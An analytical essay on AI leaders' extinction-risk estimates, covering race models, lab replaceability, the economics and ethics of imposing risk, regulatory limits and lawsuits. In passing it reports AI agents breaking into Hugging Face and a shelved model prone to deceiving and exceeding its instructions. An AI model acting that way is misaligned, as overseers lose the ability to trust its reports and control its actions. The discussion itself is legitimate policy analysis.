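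If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, racing and pacing (slowing down to match the progress of safety research) are both stable, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. If it is high, only pacing is stable. As a rough illustration, suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and by 5% when both pace. If the chance of disaster is the same every year, pacing is worth more to both firms once that chance is above 5%.

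If the yearly risk is constant, Hubinger's minimum of 10% in ten years is about 1% a year, so firms like these would race. Christiano's 50% over three years of the fastest possible development is more than 20% a year, and both firms would be better off pacing. The growth rates are made up, and real lab leaders presumably care about more than profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms gave any weight to the harm to others. A leader who believed the risk over the next few years was high, and cared about it, should therefore be eager for an agreement. Racing at full speed with no interest in an agreement would suggest that the leader thinks the near-term risk is lower.

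Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, one firm can build a large lead before the other notices, which makes pacing harder to sustain. The difference comes mainly from whether firms can respond. Knowing a rival's position is dangerous when everyone makes one irrevocable choice, but useful when a firm can speed up again after seeing its rival break an agreement. AI companies make decisions continually, so their situation is probably closer to the second case, which supports Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the labs.

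Other researchers have found conditions in which even a very high risk would not stop a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a calculation for two developers who are each either always safe or always unsafe. The only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe when an unsafe developer's chance of suffering a disaster is below about 51%, and for both to be safe when it is above about 92%. Between those thresholds, either outcome is stable.

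That disaster harms only the unsafe developer, whereas extinction would harm the safe one too, which removes much of the reward for caution. In the calculation, a safe developer facing an unsafe rival earns 5.4, while becoming unsafe too earns 68 if no disaster happens. Suppose a disaster would ruin both developers, and its probability *p* is the same whether one or both are unsafe. The expected payoff is then 5.4 × (1 − *p*) for staying safe and 68 × (1 − *p*) for becoming unsafe, so becoming unsafe is better whenever *p* is below 1. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the same effect in the race to human-level AI, where a catastrophe that both sides share "cancels out" of their calculations.

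The risk of catastrophe cancels out of a company's decision to build only if the danger is as great without the company as with it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk can deter firms because a leader that slows down makes both firms safer. The models therefore disagree largely about how replaceable a company is. Governments may face the same choice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

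### How replaceable is a leading lab?

Lab leaders assert replaceability far more often than they measure it. Replaceability is also a matter of degree, because a company's withdrawal might delay superintelligence without preventing it. Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose a two-year delay would lower the risk from 22% to 16%, or a quarter of a percentage point a month. If a company put the risk at 22% if it left, assuming its departure would cause no delay, it should lower that estimate to 21% if the delay would really be four months. That change would halve its reason for taking part, and an eight-month delay would remove the reason entirely.

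There is some reason to think the delay would be noticeable. In *P(doom)*, an essay on Amodei's proposal, the software developer Ronacher (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that matter at the frontier right now, and that Chinese labs rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Ronacher doesn't expect extinction and welcomes the copying. But if he is right about it, trailing companies depend partly on the leading ones and would slow down if the leading ones did.

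A defender of replaceability can answer that a lab's people and ideas would remain if it withdrew. If Anthropic closed, many of its researchers would probably join competitors, and its customers would certainly buy from them. In 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that says each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". This is good evidence of what people at the labs believe, but it doesn't show how long a delay would last.

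Each new company also makes it more likely that others will continue if one lab stops. According to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026), Amodei left OpenAI with colleagues in 2020 because he thought it paid too little attention to safety, and they founded Anthropic. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, later started xAI. People who feared what others might build thus created new competitors for those others to fear. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic can now each point to the other company when they say that someone else will build superintelligence if they don't.

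The usual reply is that nobody can undo the founding of these companies. Even if Anthropic made the race worse in its early years, its leaders now have to choose between staying and leaving, and leaving might hand the lead to someone less careful. That is correct about the present decision, but it weakens any appeal to the company's record, because the risk if Anthropic left today is the risk in a world where it has already helped speed up the race. To judge whether starting the company was wise, a founder would have to compare that choice with a world in which the company never existed.

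People should also be suspicious of arguments for doing what they already wanted to do, and the builders' argument supports work that makes lab leaders rich and famous. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a trillion-dollar public company that is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Those allies mostly share the founders' fears, so their departure counts somewhat against the founders' judgement, although they may have other quarrels with the company.

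An employee with valuable shares may still be right that the company reduces the risk. But when the answer depends on a difference of two percentage points, a slight bias can reverse it.

### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio's open letter of 8 October 2026, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, addresses the people who have to make this judgement, "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". In it, he admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning and says it lasted until ChatGPT appeared.

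Bengio rejects the two race arguments he hears most often: that the United States must achieve recursive self-improvement before China, and that each American company must get there first because only it would use the technology morally. He answers that neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. If that is right, it matters much less who wins, since any of them would probably cause a disaster. In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leaders' enmity towards their rivals should fall, because the rivals are no longer likely to succeed safely.

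But this doesn't refute the replaceability argument. If nobody is ready and one company stops, the others may go ahead anyway. Likewise, if one employee leaves, the lab can hire a replacement. Bengio's appeal makes the most sense as an attempt to persuade many people to leave at once, because a lab can't easily replace hundreds of its best researchers.

He also offers a third explanation for why the leaders continue, which is that they don't seem to believe they have a choice. In September he had told the UN Security Council (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*) that companies admit the catastrophic risks of their products but say they are locked in a race. Altman told the same council that "we have a choice in front of us". Bengio replies in the letter that the chief executives don't act like people who truly believe that. He quotes Coxon, who described to *Time*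 an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted the race and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible. Such people believe the figure and care about it, but have stopped thinking they can change what everyone else does.

Staff who stay may also lend a lab legitimacy. A senator who hears that many of the most worried experts work at a company may assume they have the danger under control, and so see less need for a law. Bengio thinks the labs' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, partly because those efforts can conflict with the goal of shipping the next model. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, gives a similar reason for moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. He believes competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because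 falling behind would hurt it too much, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck.

The best reason to stay is that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to change things, as Bengio grants. If everyone who worries about safety left, the remaining staff would make the same decisions with fewer objections. The public would also lose inside witnesses like Hubinger.

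Whether someone should leave depends a lot on what they would do next. Bengio's alternative is LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal to develop AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He is recruiting for LawZero, so he too has an interest in whether people leave. But LawZero and METR are both evidence against the premise that people who fear AI have no better option than building it at a frontier company.

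### What the calls for pacing show

The leaders' public position changed during 2026. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic thought the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, while OpenAI said that democratic governments should set the rules rather than private companies acting alone. By late July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In August he told staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and hoped that rivals would follow, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026). The article noted that competition law could be an obstacle to an agreement.

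Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September. Altman agreed within hours, Musk responded "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*), and Hassabis said that the direction was right. Their support for a slowdown followed from their earlier reasoning, so it does not show that they had finally admitted what their figures implied. Someone who builds only because others will build should want everyone to slow down together, and each company in the example with the 5% risk would ask for that.

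So the calls fit the builders' argument well, and they count against the view that these leaders don't care who is racing or how fast. They are weak evidence of sincerity, though, because a promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of a leader until everyone else agrees. A leader who planned to cheat would make the same promise, hoping that rivals would keep theirs. Karpf adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors that it could reach a market worth $30 trillion. A company in the lead may also call for a general slowdown because it would help preserve that lead.

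Of Amodei's three steps, limits on the pace of progress need other companies and perhaps a change in the law, and global coordination needs other governments. Anthropic took the remaining step, letting in embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. This is better evidence that it intends to keep an agreement than Amodei's call for one, since a company that meant to break an agreement would have good reason to keep inspectors out. It also makes an agreement more likely, because rivals can check that Anthropic is keeping its side.

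Sacrifices that a company makes alone are stronger evidence still. The clearest case came two weeks after the calls for pacing, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company made this decision because the model fell short on safety. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit for what seemed to be a unilateral decision, though he thinks no private company should make it.

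OpenAI also had selfish reasons for the decision. After a summer of break-ins, a deceptive model could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers, so a company that cared only about money might have shelved the model too. The same doubt about motive applies to OpenAI's announcement that it would not go public in 2026, although Anthropic went ahead with its own listing. 虎嗅网 reports that Altman said listing would be unwise while work on safety and alignment was unfinished, but companies postpone share sales for many reasons.

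Anthropic lost a $200 million Pentagon contract after insisting on a written promise that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This is its best-known sacrifice, and it shows that Anthropic will give up money for a principle. But it reveals little about whether the company's leaders believe that AI might kill everyone, because it concerned a different danger. Amodei says that the company has given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead many times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that it sometimes does admirable things at substantial cost, but finds it deeply disappointing at other times.

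Even a sincere leader might never make the largest sacrifice, which is to stop while rivals continue, because the builders argue that this would raise the risk from 20% to 22%. A leader who accepts that argument will keep building at almost any p(doom), and so will one who cares only about winning. They should behave differently if offered a binding agreement, since the sincere leader would sign it and submit to inspection, while the other would look for a reason not to.

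## May a company impose such a risk on everyone?

A leader might sincerely believe that AI carries a frightening probability of catastrophe, lower the total risk by helping to develop it, and still have no right to build it. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs the patient, even if the operation makes death less likely.

People judge such cases by different standards. Economists usually weigh expected gains against expected losses. Many philosophers start from each person's right not to be endangered without good reason. Regulators of aircraft and reactors set a maximum risk and refuse to license anything that exceeds it.

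### How much risk a richer world is worth

If the builders' premises are true, the expected-value case for a single company to take part is simple. In the earlier example, its participation lowers the risk of catastrophe from 22% to 20%, which saves about 166 million lives on average if the catastrophe is extinction. But a government that could stop every company would have to ask whether the whole gamble is worth taking.

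The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model of that choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published the following year, supposes that people can use an advanced AI for as many years as they like. Each year makes everyone about 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. When people stop, the survivors keep their higher consumption for good. Another year is worth the risk as long as:

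δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v(c) at about 6 for Americans today, because economists typically value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. At a 1% risk, another year brings an expected loss worth 6% of a year's consumption, while growth adds 10%, so people should start.

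As they get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so v(c) rises. They should stop when it reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. They should then continue for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and have run a total extinction risk of 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, because another year would bring an expected loss of 12% and a gain of only 10%.

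In a second version of the model, the risk comes all at once, when people adopt the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting in return for different benefits.

| Each doubling of consumption adds | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the one before | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
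| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth can't justify a 10% risk, because wellbeing has a ceiling. With the numbers behind the middle row, a year of life today is worth 6 units, and no amount of money could make it worth more than 7. Someone choosing between today's life and a gamble on infinite wealth should therefore accept at most a 1-in-7 chance of death, about 14%. But consumption would grow by 2% a year even without AI, so the gamble adds less than this comparison implies, and the limit falls by half to 7.1%.

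Longer lives change the answer because this ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life. In the last column, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If Amodei's 25% meant extinction, it would fail Jones's test in the lower two rows if AI only made people richer, but pass if AI doubled life expectancy. Amodei's hope that AI will cure most major diseases therefore supports the builders' case more than any forecast of economic growth does.

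Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the middle row, it lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too.

Jones models a choice between adopting AI and never having it, but he notes that waiting may be better while the risk can still fall. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number immediately, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. By this rough calculation, waiting a year would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks safety research is making progress should expect a year's delay to lower it by at least that much.

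The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and accounting for that would lower all his limits.

### Why another model allows almost no risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a far lower limit. They ask how much immediate extinction risk a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept in exchange for AI that takes over all important decisions and makes the economy grow by 30% a year. In their main case, the planner would accept no more than 0.28%. Under logarithmic utility, the same planner would accept 45%.

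The 0.28% limit depends heavily on how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. In Jones's terms, a year of life would then be worth more than 400 years of consumption, instead of 6. If people consume only 50 times the minimum, the same formula gives a limit of about 9%. So nobody should cite either 0.28% or Jones's 33% as the economically acceptable risk.

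Their estimate of what safety is worth is harder to dismiss. Even the planner who would accept a 45% risk would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year, forever, to remove an immediate 10% risk. A person can think a risk is worth taking and still think that those taking it are spending far too little to reduce it.

Growiec and Prettner also point out that a few political leaders or chief executives will probably make the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to accept existential risk. In Jones's model, poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they might reasonably accept a gamble that rich people would refuse. Averaging everyone's welfare hides these disagreements, whereas a right to refuse would give each person a say.

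### Risk without consent

If people have a right not to be killed, they also seem to have a right not to have others gamble with their lives. The AI companies have not asked the world's 8 billion people for permission, and nobody could escape an extinction by moving elsewhere.

The usual reply is that ordinary life would be impossible if people needed consent for every risk they imposed. Anyone who drives through a town slightly increases the chance that a resident will die. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, giving each resident a veto would produce "a society of stalemates". The right must therefore have exceptions, though philosophers disagree about what they are.

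According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has developed the view that a person may expose others to a risk if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits them. For example, one driver may endanger another because the other may do the same, and both benefit from being able to drive.

This defence of everyday risks doesn't extend easily to AI. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, which is roughly a 0.015% yearly risk for the average person. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 70 times as high per year. Drivers also endanger one another, whereas almost nobody outside a few companies and governments could build a superintelligence. The builders would share the danger, since extinction would kill them too, but they don't share control over whether to take the risk.

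Compensation is a further difficulty. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that a society may permit a practice that seriously endangers people if the practice prevents greater risks and nothing safer would. On this view, the society must also act as an insurer for anyone the practice harms. It can do this after a road accident, but not after human extinction, which would leave nobody to pay compensation or receive it.

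The builders' argument seems to meet Steigleder's first condition, since a company that lowers the total risk is preventing a greater one. But whether a safer option would do the same depends on who is choosing. Suppose five factories are poisoning a river, and a cleaner sixth takes some of their customers, so that total pollution falls. People downstream have no reason to want only the sixth to close, but they can still demand that the government make all six stop polluting. Steigleder likewise considers it the state's job to control dangers that many people create together. A company that accepts this reasoning may have an excuse for building today, but not for resisting a law that would also bind its rivals.

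He also thinks governments should err on the side of caution about catastrophic risks, unless the precautions create catastrophic risks of their own. Amodei could appeal to that exception, because he fears a pause would let authoritarian states build AI first.

### Whether delay violates anyone's rights

Defenders of building AI also reply that delaying it could delay cures, and that nobody has asked the sick to consent to that. Someone with an incurable cancer might accept a 10% risk of extinction for a good chance of survival. If everyone had a veto, both building and delaying could be blocked, since the patient and a healthy neighbour might object to different choices.

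Most theories of rights treat the neighbour's complaint that the company is endangering them differently from the patient's complaint that the company is failing to rescue them. Failing to rescue someone can be wrong, but the need to rescue them rarely entitles the rescuer to put strangers in mortal danger.

Steigleder is inclined to think that a parent driving a badly injured child to hospital may break the speed limit, but only as far as the parent can control the extra danger to other people. An AI company that hopes to cure diseases is in a similar position, but Hubinger has said that his company has no plan for controlling the most dangerous systems it might build.

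The patient's complaint is stronger against a government that bans AI, because a ban stops people who are trying to help. But a legislature can hear from both patients and their neighbours, and voters can replace it, so it is a better judge than a company that stands to profit. Still, no national legislature can consent on behalf of people in other countries. The lack of consent is therefore a reason to deny that the leaders of a few companies may decide by themselves whether to build superintelligence, though it doesn't prove that nobody may ever build it.

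### Cal Newport's charge

The day after Coxon resigned, the computer scientist Cal Newport made the objection much more angrily in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He described Anthropic's staff as saying that they were building a weapon of mass destruction that they probably couldn't avoid deploying by accident. He added that they had "declared that they have no interest in stopping".

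Newport uses "threatened" only in his title, and it is the wrong word. A person who makes a threat announces harm they are willing to cause, usually to get something from the listener. Hubinger was warning of harm he wanted to prevent. Neither he nor Marks speaks for the company, and the posts Newport quotes contain no refusal to stop.

The charge of recklessness is more serious, and it doesn't depend on whether the 10% is correct. Newport himself doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. But someone who fires a gun at a crowd, believing it is probably loaded, acts wrongly even if it turns out to be empty. Likewise, builders who believe their own figure are responsible for taking the risk they think exists. They can reply that they also believe they are lowering that risk, but this defends them only if they have examined that belief with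 care proportionate to the danger.

Newport also questions whether people need to take the risk to get the benefits. He says the worrying systems are agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few restrictions. In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic could stop developing them with almost no effect on their projected revenue. His follow-up the next day, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, adds that some of the most impressive AI systems, including those that study proteins, have little to do with language models.

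If such systems can produce cures for disease, most of the extra risk in the last column of Jones's table brings no benefit. A reader replied under the follow-up that companies have to test dangerous agents because rivals and hostile states will use them anyway. That would justify careful testing, but not a race to make the agents more powerful. However, Newport's estimate of the lost revenue is a guess, and Amodei expects the greatest medical advances to come from the kind of general AI that Newport thinks the companies can't build.

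### Comparing 10% with aircraft and reactors

Theories of rights don't supply a number above which a risk becomes unacceptable. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, notes that nobody has proposed a credible way to derive one, and that it would be implausible to set a limit without considering the benefits. Public authorities still have to set limits, and several have published theirs.

American and European aviation regulators require that each type of failure that could destroy an airliner happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers arrived at this figure by assuming that each aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind, so the total risk is about one in 10 million flight hours. The table converts this and three other limits to ten years, the period Hubinger's figure covers.

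| What the limit covers | Published limit | Over ten years | 10% is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures that destroy an airliner | About 1 in 10 million per flight hour in total | 0.01% for someone who flies 100 hours a year | 1,000 |
| Severe damage to the core of a US reactor | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.1% | 100 |
| Prompt death of someone living near a US reactor, from an accident there | About 1 in 2 million a year | 0.0005% | 20,000 |
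| Death of a member of the public from a hazardous British industry | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.1% | 100 |

The choice of unit matters a lot. A 10% risk spread evenly over every hour of ten years is only about 12 times the hourly limit for an airliner. The gap is much wider in the table because even frequent flyers spend little of their lives in the air, while everyone would face the risk from AI all the time. The table's ten-year comparison is more useful to someone who wants to know their chance of surviving the decade.

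Regulators also set these limits for disasters much smaller than human extinction. Damage to a reactor core may kill nobody nearby, as at Three Mile Island in 1979. Britain's safety regulator applies a stricter rule to accidents that would kill many people at once, and considers a risk of 50 or more deaths intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year. If that limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for human extinction would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. Nobody could show that any powerful technology was that safe, so governments can't simply extend the existing rules to AI. But a 10% risk of extinction over ten years exceeds even the limits for these far smaller accidents.

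### What the airliner comparison leaves out

People who hear Hubinger's figure often say that they would never board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison understates their complaint in one respect, because passengers can choose not to fly, but people cannot opt out of the risk from AI.

The comparison with aviation is a weaker guide to what one company should do. If an airline grounds an unsafe aircraft, its passengers are safe from that aircraft. If one AI company stops, its rivals may continue, leaving everyone still at risk. An aviation regulator doesn't let an airline fly an unsafe plane because a competitor's is worse, since the regulator can ground them both. Until some authority has that power over AI companies, the analogy supports creating such an authority more clearly than it supports any single company's withdrawal.

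Aircraft engineers also have records of how often parts fail, while Hubinger had no such data for superintelligence. The lack of data is a reason to doubt his 10%, but it wouldn't help him get a licence. Regulators expect an aircraft manufacturer to prove that its design is safe, so one that could offer only a guess would not get permission to carry passengers. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. Much of their disagreement with supporters of licensing is therefore about who has to produce the evidence.

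Finally, a regulator assesses a particular design operated according to the rules, but Hubinger's estimate is unconditional, so it also covers futures in which nobody builds superintelligence. To license a company, a regulator would need to know the risk if the company goes ahead and builds it, which could be much higher than 10%.

### The limit that Arthur Compton set

The builders of a dangerous technology have set their own limit on the risk of extinction at least once. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn up the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that such a reaction would lose energy too quickly to spread. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the bomb's design, took the question to Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior directors.

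People often repeat that Compton agreed to continue only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing him, 17 years after the conversation with Oppenheimer. Some later accounts change it to one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Compton gave no number in his 1956 memoir. He wrote that the bombs must never be made without a firm conclusion that they could not ignite the air or the sea, and that it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

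Bethe later denied that there had ever been a real chance of ignition. In a technical report dated August 1946, a year after the first test, Teller and two colleagues argued that the reaction would not spread, but they gave no probability of disaster and called for further work. The three-in-a-million figure is therefore better evidence of how Compton remembered his standard than of any calculation the scientists made.

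Even if Compton did use that limit of three in a million, it was not negligible. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so the expected number of deaths was roughly 7,000. Hubinger's 10% is about 33,000 times as high as that limit.

Compton's reasoning also conflicts with the builders' argument. He believed Germany might get the bomb first, yet he still thought losing the war would be better than accepting a real chance of extinction. A defender of the AI companies could object that his refusal would not have protected anyone if German scientists had then ignited the atmosphere themselves.

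But Compton had an advantage that AI companies lack, because physicists could study the danger on paper before anyone built a bomb. Since they worked in secret, though, almost nobody outside the project could check their conclusion or object to the risk. Outside checks would have been valuable, because weapons scientists sometimes made serious mistakes. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

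Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, but he didn't specify a maximum acceptable risk, so an outsider could not tell whether the company had reached the point where it should stop.

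## How the figures have been used in politics and in court

A senator may cite a lab leader's warning as expert opinion, a lawyer may present it in court as an admission, and an opponent may treat it as proof of bad faith. The leaders themselves use their warnings to argue for laws they favor. These uses rest on different inferences, and few depend on the exact percentage.

### "Even the builders say so"

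Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, argues that governments should act because even the people building AI say it could kill everyone. This is an appeal to authority, and a better one than most if those people lose money by giving the warning.

The first major political success for warnings about AI catastrophe was a statement that gave no probability. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence of 22 words which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, along with more than 100 professors of AI. Leaving out a probability helped the statement attract so many signatures, because a researcher who put extinction at 0.5% and another who put it at 50% could both sign. It also recommended no specific policy, so people who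 wanted opposite policies could sign too. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded that his government was "looking very carefully at this".

By September 2026 politicians had percentages as well. Cove reports in *Anthropic researchers warn AI could 'kill all humans' within a decade* that the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan responded to the posts by Coxon and Hubinger with "The call is coming from inside the House". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, separately called for government intervention and "extreme caution". Perry Metzger, who chairs a group that wants limits on AI regulation, replied that the threats were implausible and that the people describing them were "nuts".

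Trahan's remark counters the common suspicion that only people who don't understand AI are afraid of it. The remark is reason enough to hold hearings, because Congress can investigate a claim without believing it. Bernie Sanders went much further. Axios reported that he proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". His premise, that the builders admit AI could threaten humanity, would be true whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. To justify a ban, he also needs to show that it would lower the risk and that other countries wouldn't just keep developing superintelligence.

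A senator who cites Amodei's 25% also has to explain why Congress should ignore Amodei's opposition to a pause. The senator could reasonably answer that Amodei's warning goes against his company's interests, while his case against a pause serves them. But that answer holds only if the warning actually hurts the business, and many people thought Hubinger's post was a form of advertising.

The alarm did not produce a law that autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The next day, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, also wanted stronger rules,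 and argued in an interview for PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the country could have them without losing the race to China.

Two weeks later the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked Warner's own AI safety bill, although the Senate passed two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Senators had all heard the same warning, but it could not settle whether federal law should override state laws, or how much a duty of care would slow American companies compared with Chinese ones.

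### Reading the words back

A person's own words can also serve as an admission. On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the Statement on AI Risk, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, and Altman responded about jobs.

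Gary Marcus, a psychologist who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had still not told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He gave no probability or date and did not mention extinction. Reading the old sentence aloud had proved only that Altman wrote it, and the senators learned a little about his present views because Marcus pressed for an answer.

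Anthropic made a more formal admission in its share prospectus, which warned investors of existential risk. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a Reuters account of a version that leaked in September. That version also set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. An amendment of 10 November repeated the warning that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

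The passages that reporters and lawyers have quoted describe the risk without giving a probability. American securities law requires a company to disclose material risks, but not to estimate how likely they are. Courts judge whether an uncertain event is material by considering both its likelihood and its size, so a risk that would destroy the company and all its customers could be material even at a probability of one in a thousand. The disclosure is therefore consistent with Amodei's 25% and with a far lower estimate.

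Such a warning helps protect Anthropic from shareholders who might later complain that the company hid the danger. Others can also use the warning, and a group of non-profits quoted it in a lawsuit two days after the amendment.

### The suit of 12 November

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, which includes Musk's former company xAI, in a state court in San Francisco. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Other coverage, such as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), also led with the request for a halt.

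The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws by arguing that a company competes unfairly when it breaks them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs list five practices they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. They also allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. These allegations closely resemble California's definition of a nuisance, the area of law a town might use against a factory with poisonous smoke.

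Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, a kind of loss that California's highest court accepted from a doctors' association in 2023. So they need someone's p(doom), or better evidence, to show why a judge should grant such a drastic order, but not to bring the suit.

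Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the leaders' words to show what the companies know, in sentences that begin "Defendants know", and to show that the danger is real. The plaintiffs evidently saw that the leaders' opinions would not be enough to show the danger, so after describing the predictions they write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong", and add that science and independent experts support the predictions.

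| What a plaintiff may need to prove | How much a leader's warning helps |
|---|---|
| The company knew about the danger | A lot, if the leader was speaking about that danger |
| A reasonable company could have foreseen this kind of harm | A lot, even if the warning contains no number |
| The harm is likely | A little, because the number is an opinion |
| A particular model is unsafe | Hardly at all, if the warning is about AI in general |
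| A court order would make people safer | Not at all, if the number is an unconditional estimate |

Such statements are most useful as evidence that a company knew of a risk or could have foreseen it. Suppose a terrorist used a company's model to make a biological weapon, and the victims' families sued. If the company's chief executive had warned senators about exactly this, the company could hardly argue that the attack could not have been foreseen. Attaching a percentage to the warning would not strengthen the families' case.

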